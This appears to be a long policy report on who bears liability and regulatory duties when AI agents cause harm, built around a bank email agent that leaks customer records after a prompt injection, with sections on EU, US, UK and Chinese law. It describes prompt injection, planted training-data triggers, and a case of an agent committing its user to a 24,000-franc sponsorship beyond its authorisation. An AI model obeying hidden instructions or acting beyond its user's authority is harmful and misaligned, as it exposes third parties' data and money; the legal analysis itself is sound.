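*Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (Hay and Spier, 2005) works out when this argument holds. Its main examples are guns and cars, where a buyer uses a product and hurts somebody else. In the bank's case, the bank is the buyer and its customers are the people hurt. The model assumes that makers compete perfectly and that both maker and buyer can reduce the risk. It also assumes that buyers can see how safe a product is when they buy it, but makers can't control how carefully buyers will use it.

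If buyers can pay for all the harm they cause, it is best to hold only them liable, because they will then use the product carefully, demand the right safety features, and buy no more of it than they should. If they can't pay in full, and all buyers are alike, the best form of strict liability makes buyers pay what they can and the maker pay the rest.

The result depends on buyers knowing how safe the product is. If the bank can't tell a better-trained model from a worse one, it has no reason to pay extra, and the yearly cost goes back up to €55,000, wasting the same €12,000 as the court's mistake did. Published test results may help, but they go out of date as attackers improve. Competition is also far from perfect because there are few developers.

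Making developers cover the damages their customers can't pay can drive away safe customers when others are much riskier. In an example from Hay and Spier, a product costs $10 to make. Of its buyers, 99% cause no harm and value it at $12.99, while 1% cause $300 of harm each and value it at $310.01. None of them can pay damages. If the maker has to pay, it must charge everyone $13 to cover the average harm. The harmless buyers leave, the price rises to $310, and only the harmful ones remain. A model developer that charged all its customers the same price could lose careful firms this way, though it might keep them if it can see how customers use the model and charge riskier ones more.

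Hay and Spier leave out the cost of lawsuits. They also assume a single maker and leave open how far responsibility should extend when there are several. They ask, for example, whether the suppliers of the fertiliser, diesel fuel and rented truck used in the Oklahoma City bombing should all have been responsible. The same question arises for an AI agent that uses one company's model, another's tools and a third's data.

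### When a weak rule for deployers makes things worse

A regulator might try to ensure the bank's precaution directly by setting a minimum standard for companies that build on or deploy AI models. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) argues that such a standard can make the finished product less safe if it is too low and doesn't apply to the developer.

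In the simplest version of the model, safety is a single number. The developer first raises it from zero, and a downstream company then raises it further. Each company's cost rises with the square of its contribution, so contributing twice as much costs four times as much. The two companies share the product's revenue, which is proportional to its final safety.

Suppose the developer and the downstream company share revenue equally, and all the model's cost and revenue factors are 1. Without regulation, each company adds 0.25 to the product's safety, for a total of 0.5. If a regulator requires the downstream company to reach 0.49, the developer stops contributing, because the downstream company will have to reach 0.49 even if it starts from nothing. Safety falls to 0.49, all of it contributed by the downstream company, which makes almost no profit. The developer's profit rises from 0.1875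 to 0.245.

That drop is small, but the model's formulas imply a larger one under a weaker rule. A minimum of 0.38 would reduce safety to 0.38. A minimum below 0.375 would have no effect, because the developer would earn more by contributing as before. A minimum of 0.5 or more can't reduce safety, because it is at least as high as the safety level without regulation.

Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this simple version, some minimum backfires whenever both companies get part of the revenue. They also show that regulating both companies can help everyone. If the developer has to reach 0.5 and the downstream company 1, the product is twice as safe as without regulation, and each company's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. Regulation helps because both companies would have liked to do more, but neither could trust the other to do its part.

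The proof covers only safety. When the researchers added the product's performance, they relied on simulations of almost 50,000 games, which showed both the harmful and the beneficial effects. The model is theoretical, so it can't show whether any real rule has backfired. It also assumes that safer products earn more. Because it has no accidents or lawsuits, it leaves out the possibility that fear of liability would keep the developer contributing.

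A further assumption is that the regulator can measure safety and enforce its minimum perfectly. To avoid the harmful range, the regulator would also have to know how safe products would be without the rule, which is unlikely if it can't test models itself. Setting requirements for both companies is probably safer, but the developer's requirement is harder to check.

### The "Reasonable Agent" and other recent proposals

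Some legal scholars want courts to start with what happened between the user and the agent. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) proposes that courts use the agent's log to find the step at which it departed from what its user had authorised. In one of Yao's cases, a user asked his agent to arrange a speaking opportunity at Davos, and while he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs.

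Yao separates harms where the agent chose a bad way to pursue the user's goal from harms where it pursued a different goal. In the Davos case, the agent was still trying to get its user to the event, so the company that gave it such wide powers may be liable, and the user may share the blame if he knowingly let it make contracts. Yao compares an agent that abandons the user's goal to an employee who has left work on private business. In that case, the user is not liable, and the developer is strictly liable for a defective design.

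The bank's leak seems to belong in the second group, because sending records to a stranger has nothing to do with answering a customer's email. The bank would then pay nothing and have no reason to spend its €15,000. The yearly cost is €68,000 if "developer" means the company that trained the model, and €55,000 if it means whoever built the agent, which here is the bank. Yao's scheme does not clearly distinguish between these two meanings, and none of the four cases it covers involves an outside attacker.

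Yao's "Reasonable Agent" standard does better, because it lists what a careful developer should build:

- a request for confirmation before any high-risk action, such as one that is irreversible or affects third parties
- clear information about how certain the system is and what its sources are
- regular checks that the agent is still pursuing the user's goal
- logs that nobody can secretly alter

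The first requirement would probably have stopped the leak if the agent had to ask a bank employee before sending records to an unknown address. A court can check whether such a feature exists without knowing much about machine learning, but it is harder to tell whether it works. Yao acknowledges that users may get used to confirmation requests, and an employee who approves hundreds of emails a day may well approve the wrong one.

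The list also leaves out the developer's €8,000 precaution of training the model to resist hidden instructions. A court that treated the list as complete would make the same €12,000 mistake as one that thought the developer could do nothing. The requirement for logs is more useful here. Yao would let courts hold missing or selective records against the company that controlled them, which would give both the bank and the developer a reason to keep evidence that outsiders can't collect.

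*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) offers a broader method that could cover both precautions. A court would examine how the AI system pursued its goals, what it could predict, and what safeguards it had. The court would then graph how people, companies and AI systems contributed to the harm, and use the graph to divide blame among developers, fine-tuners, deployers and users. For the bank, the graph could include both the model's training and the agent's permissions.

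Turning such a graph into percentages is harder. One natural method is to compare how much each company's precaution would have reduced the risk. On its own, the developer's precaution removes two percentage points and the bank's removes three, so the developer's share is 40%. But if the court measures how much each precaution removes when the other is already in place, the reductions are one point and two points, and the developer's share is 33%. Under a negligence rule, both companies would take care whichever measure the court used. If a contract adopted these percentages as a fixed split, the developer would have just enough reason to take its precaution at 40% but would not take it at 33%.

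## What duties does the law impose before anything goes wrong?

Liability rules determine who pays after a leak. Lawmakers can also order companies to take precautions beforehand and give a public body the power to check that they did. As of December 2026, very little AI-specific law does this for the bank's email agent. The European Union has postponed its security requirements for high-risk AI systems, and American state laws on advanced AI cover only the developers of the most powerful models. The bank's own duties come mostly from older law on personal data and banking.

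A duty is more useful if somebody can check it. An official with no technical training can check whether a bank kept its logs for six months. But somebody has to attack an AI agent to find out whether it resists hidden instructions. Many duties fall in between. For example, when a company has to write a test report, the official can see that the report exists but can't judge whether the test was any good.

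### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its duties on "providers" and "deployers". The provider of a system is the company that puts it on the market under its own name, so the integrator is the provider of the bank's agent, and the developer is the provider of the model inside it.

The Act reserves many of its duties for high-risk systems, which it defines in two lists. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including employment, education and credit assessment. Annex I lists EU safety laws for products such as medical devices, and an AI system that is a safety component of such a product can be high-risk too. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives credit scoring that prevents someone from getting a loan as an example of a high-risk use. Because the lists classify systems by purpose, an agent that answers routine emails is probably on neither, even if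 it can open every customer's record. The damage from a prompt injection depends on what the system can access.

If the bank bought an agent that assessed loan applications, the high-risk rules would cover it once they apply. *Article 15*, on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk site, requires the provider to design such a system for an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". The system must resist outsiders who try to alter its use or outputs by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider must also take measures against poisoned training data, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. An applicant who hides instructions in a loan application is clearly trying to alter the system's output, though the article doesn't mention prompt injection.

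No current language model resists such attacks completely, so much depends on what "appropriate" means. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* notes that the Act doesn't clearly define the article's main terms, and Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal shortcomings in the article. Suppose each attack on the loan agent has a 0.5% chance of success. Article 15 doesn't specify whether that rate is low enough, or how many attempts the provider should assume an attacker will make. It requires the Commission to encourage methods for measuring accuracy and robustness, but that sentence doesn't mention cybersecurity.

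The provider usually does the first check itself. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a copy of the Act's text, lists the steps: the provider puts the system through a conformity assessment, signs a declaration that it meets the law, and attaches the CE mark. Of the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, currently involve a notified body, which is a private organisation authorised to certify products. The provider of a loan agent assesses its own system, and a public authority may or may not review the result later.

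Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* turns the article's requirements into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the provider has completed and recorded its robustness tests. An official could answer these from a file. But in the browser-agent experiments described earlier, revised attacks succeeded far more often than unchanged ones against the same models. A provider that ran only the unchanged attacks could honestly report a reassuringly low attack success rate. To spot the problem, the official would have to know which attacks were missing.

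### How a deployer becomes a provider

The Act doesn't fix a company's role permanently. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, which includes the amendments of July 2026, turns a deployer into the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk
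- changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk

The third is the easiest to do by accident. If the bank's staff notice that the email agent is good at summarising customers' finances and start using it to decide who gets a loan, the bank becomes the provider of a high-risk system and has to show that the system meets Article 15. The integrator is no longer the provider of that system, so the duty has moved to the company that probably knows least about how the model behaves under attack.

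Article 25 tries to make up for this by requiring the first provider to cooperate with the new one. Under the 2026 amendments, that includes sharing technical documentation, known limitations and ways of failing, and giving enough access to test the system. The British code of practice asks developers to share roughly the same things voluntarily. However, a first provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. A lawyer can easily add that clause to every contract, so many integrators probably will include it.

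A separate rule in the same article may still help the bank. A provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its models, tools or components must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. An official can easily check that the contract exists, but needs more knowledge to tell whether the access it grants would let the bank run a serious test.

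What counts as a substantial modification is less clear. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels regulation research centre CERRE, notes that AI systems change frequently and that the Commission's AI Office was still writing guidelines on the question. The question will come up repeatedly for an agent whose underlying model changes every few months.

A different test applies to a company that trains a general-purpose model further. According to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the Act itself doesn't settle who is responsible in this case. Under Commission guidelines, the company becomes the provider of a new model if it uses more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. A bank that trained a model on its old correspondence would use a tiny fraction of that. Anyone can apply this test from computing records, but it measures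 the size of a change and not its effect on security. The poisoning experiments described earlier show how little text it can take to plant a dangerous behaviour.

### What deployers have to do

A deployer that does not modify the system has lighter duties, set out in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*. The bank must use its loan agent according to the provider's instructions, have competent people oversee it, and keep its logs for at least six months. If the bank has reason to think the agent presents a serious risk even when used as instructed, it must stop using the agent and inform the provider and the authority. A bank that follows the governance rules in financial law counts as meeting the monitoring duty.

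Nearly all of these duties produce records. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that the main question is whether a company can show evidence of how it uses, monitors and logs each system. A bank inspector is used to reviewing such records and can see who oversees the agent and when they last looked at the log. The inspector would find it harder to tell whether those people would recognise an injection.

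Article 26 does not directly require the bank to limit which records an agent can open or where it can send them, though these limits would have done the most to prevent the leak. The bank has to set these limits only if the provider's instructions require it. If the instructions don't cover permissions, a bank can connect the agent to everything and still follow them.

### The largest models

Article 55 is the part of the Act already in force that is most relevant to the bank's email agent. It applies to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that comes from the most capable models and can spread widely through the products built on them. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, these developers must assess and reduce such risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and the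 physical infrastructure it runs on. They must also evaluate the model, including by attacking it themselves. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*.

The cybersecurity duty applies more clearly to the theft of weights than to the bank's leak, because a thief who copies the weights has defeated the model's protection, while a stranger whose email misleads the bank's agent has exploited the way an intact model normally works. The duty to evaluate and reduce systemic risk might cover prompt injection, since one weakness in a popular model affects thousands of agents at once, but a single leak at one bank is probably too small to count as systemic.

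The developer can do much of the testing itself. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 114*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, allows for "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate. The AI Office receives the developer's account of what it tested and found. The Office can also demand more documents and information, and evaluate the model itself, for example through a programming interface or the source code. It needs staff who know what to look for to use those powers well.

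The bank's agent would also have several supervisors. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, confirms that the Commission alone supervises general-purpose models. Its AI Office also generally supervises systems, such as ChatGPT, that a company or corporate group builds on its own model. When the integrator and the developer are unrelated, a national authority supervises the integrator's system. For a bank's high-risk systems, that is normally the financial supervisor. If a high-risk agent failed because the model had a weakness and both the integrator and the bank were careless, no single authority would be responsible for supervising the developer, the integrator and the bank.

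### Who decides what is appropriate?

EU lawmakers left words such as "appropriate" vague on purpose. In EU product law, the statute sets the aim and technical standards supply the detail. The Commission asked two private European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for the AI Act. Their members are national standards bodies, which send experts to the drafting committees. Many of those experts work for companies that the standards will affect. This is understandable, since the companies employ many of the people who know the subject, but it means the regulated industry helps define adequate security.

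Once the Commission has accepted a standard and published its reference, a company that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity". An authority must assume that the company complies with the parts of the law that the standard covers, unless there is evidence to the contrary. Companies can use another method, but they must then show that it is as good. A standard makes the work much easier for an authority with few experts, because an inspector can compare a product with a list of specific requirements. But the inspector is likely to miss any attack that the list leaves out.

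Until there is a standard for Article 55, developers can rely on a code of practice, which the AI Office arranged for independent experts to draft with input from developers and others. The code has less legal weight than a standard would, because following it doesn't create a presumption of conformity. Following the ETSI standard described earlier doesn't create one either, because the Commission didn't request that standard under the AI Act.

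### What the EU postponed, and why

The Digital Omnibus gives late standards as a main reason for the delay, along with missing guidance and the slow creation of national authorities. Without the delay, companies would have had to meet requirements in August 2026 before anyone had finished writing what they meant in practice, and in some countries the bodies meant to supervise them didn't exist yet.

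The amendment postpones the rules for Annex III uses until 2 December 2027 and those for systems in Annex I products until 2 August 2028. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the postponed uses. Articles 15, 25 and 26 are in the postponed part of the Act, so the bank can't yet become a provider, and take on a provider's duties, by changing its agent's purpose.

The Commission had proposed starting the rules when the standards were ready. Parliament and the member states' governments chose fixed dates instead, as CERRE describes. Companies will therefore know when the rules start, but may not know exactly what they require. If the cybersecurity standard is late again, Article 15 will take effect anyway, and companies and inspectors will have to decide for themselves what "appropriate" means.

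The law also exempts older products. If a provider lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Most AI products change so often that they probably won't keep this exemption for long. But the exemption could discourage safety improvements, since a company that redesigns a weak agent to make it safer could lose it.

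### Duties on makers of digital products

The Cyber Resilience Act, another EU law of 2024, covers software and connected devices whether or not they contain AI. Makers must design products to be secure, sell them without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and supply security updates, normally for at least five years. They must also take care when they use components from other companies. These duties start on 11 December 2027, but since 11 September 2026 makers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a vulnerability in their product.

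Whether this covers the bank's agent depends on how the integrator sells it. Software that the bank installs counts as a product under the law, as does any remote processing by the maker that the software needs to work. The law generally doesn't cover a service that the bank only opens in a browser.

The Digital Omnibus repeats a shortcut from the Cyber Resilience Act for high-risk AI systems that both that Act and the AI Act cover. A product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, as far as its declaration of conformity covers them. This saves companies from proving the same thing twice, but the Cyber Resilience Act's ideas come from ordinary software, where a vulnerability is usually a specific mistake that a patch can remove. EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft's assistant, fits that description.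 Language models' tendency to follow instructions from strangers is also known and exploitable, but no maker can patch it. If it counted as a known exploitable vulnerability, nobody could lawfully sell an agent that reads email. A regulator will probably read the term more narrowly, but then it needs another way to decide which agents are too easy to mislead.

| Who has the duty in the EU | What it must do | From when | Who checks | What a check requires |
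|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of a model with systemic risk | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep "adequate" cybersecurity | 2 August 2025 | AI Office | Documents for reports, technical testing for the rest |
| Provider of a high-risk system, often the integrator | Achieve "appropriate" cybersecurity and complete a conformity assessment | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Usually the provider itself, then a public authority | Technical testing |
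| Deployer that turns a system into a high-risk one | Everything a provider must do | Same dates | Same as for a provider | Documents for the change of purpose, technical testing for the security |
| Other deployers of high-risk systems | Follow instructions, oversee, monitor and keep logs | Same dates | National authority, normally the financial supervisor for banks | Mostly documents |
| Maker of a digital product | Report exploited vulnerabilities | 11 September 2026 | National cybersecurity response teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency receive the reports | Documents, if the maker notices the attack |
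| Maker of a digital product | Design securely and supply updates | 11 December 2027 | Usually the maker itself, then a national authority | Documents for updates, technical testing for the design |

### What already binds the bank

Customers' records still have legal protection despite the postponement. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, has required security measures "appropriate" to the risk since 2018. It covers the bank's email agent because the agent handles personal data. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks to manage the risks of their computer systems, including risks that suppliers introduce, and to test the systems regularly.

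These laws probably give supervisors enough authority to object to an email agent with unlimited access to customer records. But they contain nothing specific about prompt injection, so a supervisor has to know about the problem before it can ask the bank the right question. They also mostly leave out the developer, since it may never deal with the bank directly.

### California and New York

The American Enterprise Institute's comparison *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on the most advanced AI models, known as frontier models. These laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

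California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks. The framework must cover how they protect the weights of unreleased models from theft and tampering. Before releasing a new model, they must publish a report on it, including a summary of their risk assessments. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

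SB 53 lets each developer set its own security standard, without requiring any particular level of security. A developer breaks the law if it fails to publish a standard, doesn't keep to it or makes false statements about it. Anyone can check whether a standard has been published by visiting the developer's website. An official would need evidence from inside the company to check whether the developer protects its weights as described, and the law doesn't require an outside audit. It does protect certain employees who report serious dangers, and their reports may be the state's best source of such evidence.

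SB 53 is also aimed at disasters. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The bank's €2 million leak falls far below that threshold. Developers have to report serious incidents to California's emergency services office, normally within 15 days, but a theft of model weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. So if thieves copied a leading model and nobody was hurt, the developer might have no duty under this law to tell the state.

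New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025, and its final version closely follows California's SB 53. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. The office is the more interesting difference because it could build up its own expertise over time, whereas SB 53 sends reports to an emergency services office and leaves enforcement to lawyers. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so developers have no duties under it yet.

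### Three proposals in Congress

There is no comparable federal statute. Mollenkamp reported in CQ-Roll Call that President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

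Three competing proposals in Congress would turn such checks into law. The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bipartisan bill that would have required large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has since revised it, but its Republican co-author has not formally joined her. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, but it is the only one of the three with a Republican backer.

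Hashim and colleagues describe a structure that the proposals share. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up a system of evaluations, and the government could block dangerous models. None of the proposals would override stronger state laws. For a regulator that lacks expertise, the most important difference between them is who would do the testing.

| Proposal | What developers would have to do | Who would test the models |
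|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Undergo evaluation, without binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations |
| MONITOR Act | Get approval before releasing an advanced model | Independent verification organisations |
| SAFE AI Act | Meet safety standards set by the government, and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow if the government requires them | Government evaluators working inside the companies |

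Of the three, only the SAFE AI Act would have the government test models directly, including before a company uses them internally. It would therefore need the most public experts, but the government would see the evidence firsthand. Under the other two, the government would need fewer testers but would still have to tell a good verification organisation from a bad one. This judgement matters most under the MONITOR Act, where a poor report could lead the government to approve a dangerous model.

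All three depend on somebody knowing how to run the tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises another proposed federal framework because its risk evaluations and third-party audits rely on "methodologies and deliverables that do not yet exist". The objection seems to apply here too. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only after 18 months, which could allow time to develop the tests, but Hashim and colleagues consider that delay the draft's biggest problem because AI is advancing so quickly.

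The proposals, as Hashim and colleagues describe them, put their main duties on developers. They would do little to make an integrator restrict an agent's tools or a bank restrict the agent's access to records.

### Britain and China

Britain has no general AI statute. Its code of practice on AI security divides the work more sensibly than most of the laws above, because it sets out duties for developers, integrators and deployers, but following it is voluntary. British banks are subject to data protection law and financial supervision, much like European banks. The government's AI Security Institute employs specialists who can test leading models, so it has the technical expertise that regulators usually lack. But it depends on developers' cooperation and has no regulatory powers, so it cannot block a release.

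China goes much further in turning vague requirements into numbers. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities. In 2024, the national cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical document that set pass marks. A company had to inspect at least 4,000 randomly chosen pieces of training data by hand and find at least 96% of them acceptable. Its model had to give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of test questions and refuse at least 95% of the questions it was supposed to refuse. A national standard on the same subject followed in 2025.

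An official can rerun a list of questions without understanding how the model works, so these duties are far easier to check than an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity. But the questions mostly concern forbidden content, such as politically sensitive material, because that is what the Chinese government most wants to control. A model could pass the whole test and still follow a stranger's instructions to send out the bank's customer records.

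## Who pays after a failure, in court and under contract?

In Europe, the customers whose records leaked can probably get compensation from the bank, because privacy law requires the bank to prove its security was good enough. The bank will struggle to pass the cost on to the integrator or the developer, whose contracts are likely to limit what they owe. From 9 December 2026, a new EU law makes software companies strictly liable for certain kinds of harm, but not for leaked records.

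### The customers' claim against the bank

The General Data Protection Regulation lets anyone who suffers damage from a breach of its rules claim compensation from the organisation that decided how to use the data, which here is the bank. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which criminals had hacked Bulgaria's tax agency and published the data of millions of people. The court held that the agency had to prove its security measures were appropriate, and that it wasn't excused just because criminals had caused the leak. It also held that a well-founded fear of future misuse can count as damage.

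When a customer relies on this law, the bank has to justify letting an agent that reads strangers' emails open every customer's record, and the customer doesn't have to explain how a language model works. Such access is hard to justify when Britain's cybersecurity agency has published advice against it. But the sums may be small. In 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested that about €100 could be enough compensation for losing control of data that outsiders had collected from Facebook. At that rate, a leak of 20,000 customers' records would cost the bank €2 million if all of them claimed, and most of them probably wouldn't.

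The customers may also have a claim against the integrator and the developer. A company that handles data on the bank's behalf is liable if it breaks its own duties under the regulation, which include security. The integrator is probably such a company, and so is the developer if the emails pass through its servers, as they do when the integrator pays for online access to the model. If the integrator had downloaded a model with published weights, the developer would not have handled the records, and the customers would have no such claim against it.

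Different rules apply to stolen money. EU payment law normally requires a bank to refund a payment that the customer didn't authorise, so the bank would bear the loss if its own agent sent a customer's money to a thief. Who pays is less clear when the agent belongs to the customer. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give an AI agent their login details will bear any resulting losses.

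American law limits how much consumers can lose through unauthorised transfers, but the Consumer Bankers Association, which represents US retail banks, thinks this limit may not apply if the customer gave their credentials to an AI agent. Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, warns that agents could greatly increase what banks owe under the same rules. Who bears the loss depends largely on whether a court treats the agent like a friend who borrowed the customer's bank card.

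### Software as a defective product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law on defective products, written when most products were physical. The new directive makes manufacturers strictly liable to people harmed by a defective product, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers software whether the user installs it or reaches it over the internet, and in this respect it is broader than the Cyber Resilience Act.

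The integrator of the bank's agent is a manufacturer under these rules, as is a company that sells somebody else's agent under its own brand or a bank that builds an agent for its own use. The developer is liable as the maker of a component if a defect in its model made the agent defective. It can avoid liability by proving that the fault lay in the design of the finished agent, and it would surely point to the agent's unlimited access to records.

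For the bank's customers, the difficulty is the short list of losses that the directive covers.

| What the agent does | Can the customer claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Permanently deletes a customer's private photos | Yes |
| Deletes photos that the customer can download again for free | Usually not, because there is no financial loss |
| Deletes a self-employed customer's business records | No |
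| Sends a customer's records to a stranger | No, though privacy law may help |
| Loses a customer's money | No |
| Causes a medically recognised illness | Yes |

The preamble distinguishes destroyed data from leaked data and leaves leaks to privacy law. It also rules out claims based only on financial loss, an invasion of privacy or discrimination. A customer who became clinically depressed after the leak might have a claim for the illness, but would have to show that the agent's defect caused it. Companies can't claim under the directive, so the bank can't use it to recover its own losses.

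When the directive does apply, manufacturers have few ways to avoid liability. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as the public is entitled to expect, or as safe as the law requires, and courts must consider cybersecurity requirements when judging this. In the preamble, European Union lawmakers add that a manufacturer can't make a defective product safe by listing everything that might go wrong. A warning in the manual about prompt injection is therefore no defence by itself. A company that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. An attacker's involvement doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability either.

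A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. It loses this defence if it could have supplied an update needed to keep the product safe, such as a security update, and didn't. It may have a defence if it offered the update and the owner didn't install it, but that will rarely help a developer that runs the model on its own servers.

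The rule works best for flaws that an update can remove, like EchoLeak, and less well for prompt injection in general. A court would have to decide whether a newer, more resistant model was "necessary to maintain safety" or just a better product. The directive doesn't treat a product as defective merely because a better one exists.

Manufacturers also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced knowledge available at the time. This defence can't apply to prompt injection, which has been publicly known for years, but it might protect a developer whose model contains a planted trigger that no test could have found.

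The directive covers products that go on sale or into use after 8 December 2026. (A correction in May changed the date from 9 December.) Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but a substantial modification, including a software update, can make an old product count as new. Many agents will probably come under the new rules this way.

Each member state also has to write the directive into national law, and some are late. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported on 4 December that Austria's parliament still had no government bill. An EU directive generally doesn't bind private companies until national law implements it, so Austrian victims may have to rely on older law until then. Someone who loses compensation because of the delay may be able to claim it from the state.

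### Proving a defect inside a model

Even under strict liability, the victim has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. Suppose an agent wipes a customer's private photos after reading a malicious email. The customer sees only that the photos are gone, while the companies have the logs and test results.

Under the directive, if the customer presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court can also require the manufacturer to present that evidence in a form that is easy to understand. If the manufacturer refuses to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective.

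If the evidence is still too technical, the court can presume a defect, a causal link or both. The customer has to show that what the court would presume is at least likely to be true and would be excessively difficult to prove. According to the preamble, machine learning can be a reason for such difficulty, and the customer doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. The manufacturer can try to disprove anything the court presumes.

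A court will also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. The cybersecurity rules in Article 15 of the AI Act seem to be such a requirement, but they have been postponed, so they won't support this presumption until December 2027 at the earliest.

A judge still has to decide how safe an agent must be, much like an official applying Article 15. The presumptions help a customer who can't see inside the system, but they don't set that standard. One successful attack doesn't prove that a model falls below what the public can expect.

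### The directive that the Commission withdrew

In 2022, the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have covered many of the losses that the Product Liability Directive leaves out. It concerned negligence claims under national law, so it could have applied to financial loss or an invasion of privacy where national law allows compensation for these. Both companies and individuals could have used it.

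Under the proposal's two main provisions, courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system that might have caused harm. If a victim showed that a company was at fault, courts could also have presumed that the fault led to the AI system's harmful output, as long as such a link was reasonably likely.

It would have helped only modestly in the bank's case. The email agent probably isn't high-risk, so the special disclosure power wouldn't have applied, and the presumption would have applied only if the court found the causal link excessively difficult to prove. The victim would still have had to show that somebody was careless, which is often the hardest part when the evidence concerns how a developer trained its model.

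The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 revived the argument. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports on an October debate in the European Parliament, where Alex Agius Saliba of the Socialists and Democrats called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a new liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI.

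Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right group, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. This doesn't quite answer the demand, because the Act sets duties for companies but doesn't determine who compensates victims. The group isn't entirely united either. In an interview in Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute named Axel Voss, a German member in it, among those who see gaps in the law.

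### English law and the knife maker

Britain has chosen to rely on existing law. In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior judges, lawyers and industry experts, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, which Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted. It concludes that English law can deal with harm from AI without a special liability regime. The statement isn't binding, but English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* (2026).

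An AI system isn't a legal person, so the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) looks for a liable person or company behind it. It expects contracts to settle most disputes between businesses and negligence to settle most of the rest. Strict liability for products has a small role, because the Consumer Protection Act 1987 generally covers software only when it is part of a physical object, which excludes an agent that runs on a bank's computers. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the taskforce as concluding that when nobody is at fault, "the risk of harm lies where it falls", which means the victim bears it. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, is reviewing whether this should change.

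In a negligence claim, the developer is the hardest of the three companies to hold liable. A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the fullest of the law firms' accounts, reports that the taskforce thinks a developer is unlikely to owe a duty to people harmed by unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses of a general-purpose model. The maker of a specialised application is more exposed to liability, especially if it should have known that the application would make harmful errors that users would struggle to notice. But answering email is a foreseeable use of a language model, so a developer may have less protection when its model runs an email agent.

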